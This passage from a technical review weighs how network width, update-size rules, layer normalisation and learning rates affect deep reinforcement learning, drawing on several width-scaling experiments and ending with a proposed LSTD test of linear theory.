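| ObGD, when its limit applies | 1/(κp) | 1/κ |
| Separate bound for each weight | Less than η | Less than ηp |
| Fixed fraction of the error | c\|δ\|/p | c\|δ\| |

In a single linear layer, moving each weight less doesn't slow learning, because more weights contribute to the prediction. In a deep network, ObGD has the drawback that widening one layer also shrinks the steps in all the others. The weakness of the separate bounds is that η still has to shrink as the layer widens, as it does for plain SGD.

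The fixed-fraction rule controls the change in prediction only at the current state. If another state's features are ten times as large and point in the same direction, its prediction moves ten times as far. Sharifnassab and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though a safeguard against it did not help on their benchmarks.

### Experiments that vary the width

Experiments on widening networks in deep reinforcement learning give conflicting results, and none isolates the final layer as the linear theory does. Sokar and Castro (2025) come closest in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Rainbow, an agent that learns Atari games from pixels. Its convolutional layers feed a dense layer of 512 units, which supplies the final layer's features. Widening only the dense layer, by up to eight times, lowered performance across 20 games.

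Double descent is an unlikely explanation. The replay buffer held a million transitions, over 200 times the largest width of 4,096, so the layer was probably far below the threshold. Sokar and Castro trace the problem to the connection between the convolutional layers and the dense one. After widening, many dense units were almost inactive. Averaging each convolutional feature map into a single number before the dense layer made wider networks perform much better. The final layer received the same number of features with and without this averaging, so its width alone cannot have caused the decline.

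Replacing the dense layer with several smaller expert networks also helps. *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL* (2024) reports gains that grow with the number of experts. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same design but replaced squared error with cross-entropy, which improved scores by a similar factor for every number of experts. The choice of loss therefore affects comparisons of width. Rainbow predicts a distribution over 51 values instead of fitting one number by squared error.

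Width helps more often in simulated control tasks, where many agents train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values. *Temporal Difference Learning with Constrained Initial Representations* (2026) widened both from 128 to 1,024 units on nine tasks, and returns generally rose before levelling off. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) also found gains up to 1,024 units, but its largest network stopped improving unless the experimenters added layer normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer's units to a common mean and variance. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) varied width from 256 to 4,096 units but not depth, because earlier work had found width more useful. Its critics were also regularised.

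Normalisation can matter as much as the update rule. When Sharifnassab and colleagues removed layer normalisation on a simulated humanoid, their method's average return fell from 6,227 to 2,776, and the earlier streaming method's fell from 4,920 to 651. Layer normalisation may also change how far the features move. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) gives a bound implying that, with layer normalisation, the effect of one hidden unit's incoming weights on the value shrinks like 1/√p, so widening a normalised layer could make its training lazier.

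The learning rate is another confound. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) widened the policy and value networks of PPO, a standard method, from 256 units per layer to as many as 4,096. Performance fell severely, but dividing the learning rate by the widening factor, or by its square root, partly prevented this. Some of the harm attributed to width therefore probably comes from updates that overshoot.

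*FERPO* (2026) tested the critic separately by varying its width and keeping the actor fixed, on a task where a simulated humanoid learns to walk. Halving the critic's width from 124 to 62 units cut the mean return from 23.04 to 6.29 with one method and from 22.12 to 4.19 with another. Each method had only two runs at these widths. The result shows that a critic can be too narrow, but not how many features its final layer needs, because all of the critic's hidden layers changed width together.

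*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to the random-feature setting, training a dense layer of 32, 64 or 128 units on top of frozen random convolutional layers to play Pong. All six networks played almost perfectly but used only 3 to 14 of their dense units. At a width of 128, one network used 5 units and another used 14. If this holds more generally, the width of a trained layer can greatly overstate the number of features the final layer uses.

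Reinforcement learning also differs from regression in theory for networks with trained features. *Scaling Effects and Uncertainty Quantification in Neural Actor Critic Algorithms* (2026) finds a trade-off between bias and variance in wide actor and critic networks. In the corresponding regression problem, the bias fades quickly enough during training to be negligible. The paper conjectures that the bias persists in reinforcement learning because the agent learns online, because the actor and critic affect each other, or both.

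One could test the linear theory directly by freezing the lower layers, refitting the final layer by LSTD, and varying its width around the number of distinct states, while holding the data and penalty constant. Brellmann and colleagues ran this test with random features on small problems. Repeating it on a pretrained network would show whether the peak occurs at the number of distinct states or at the smaller number of strong directions.
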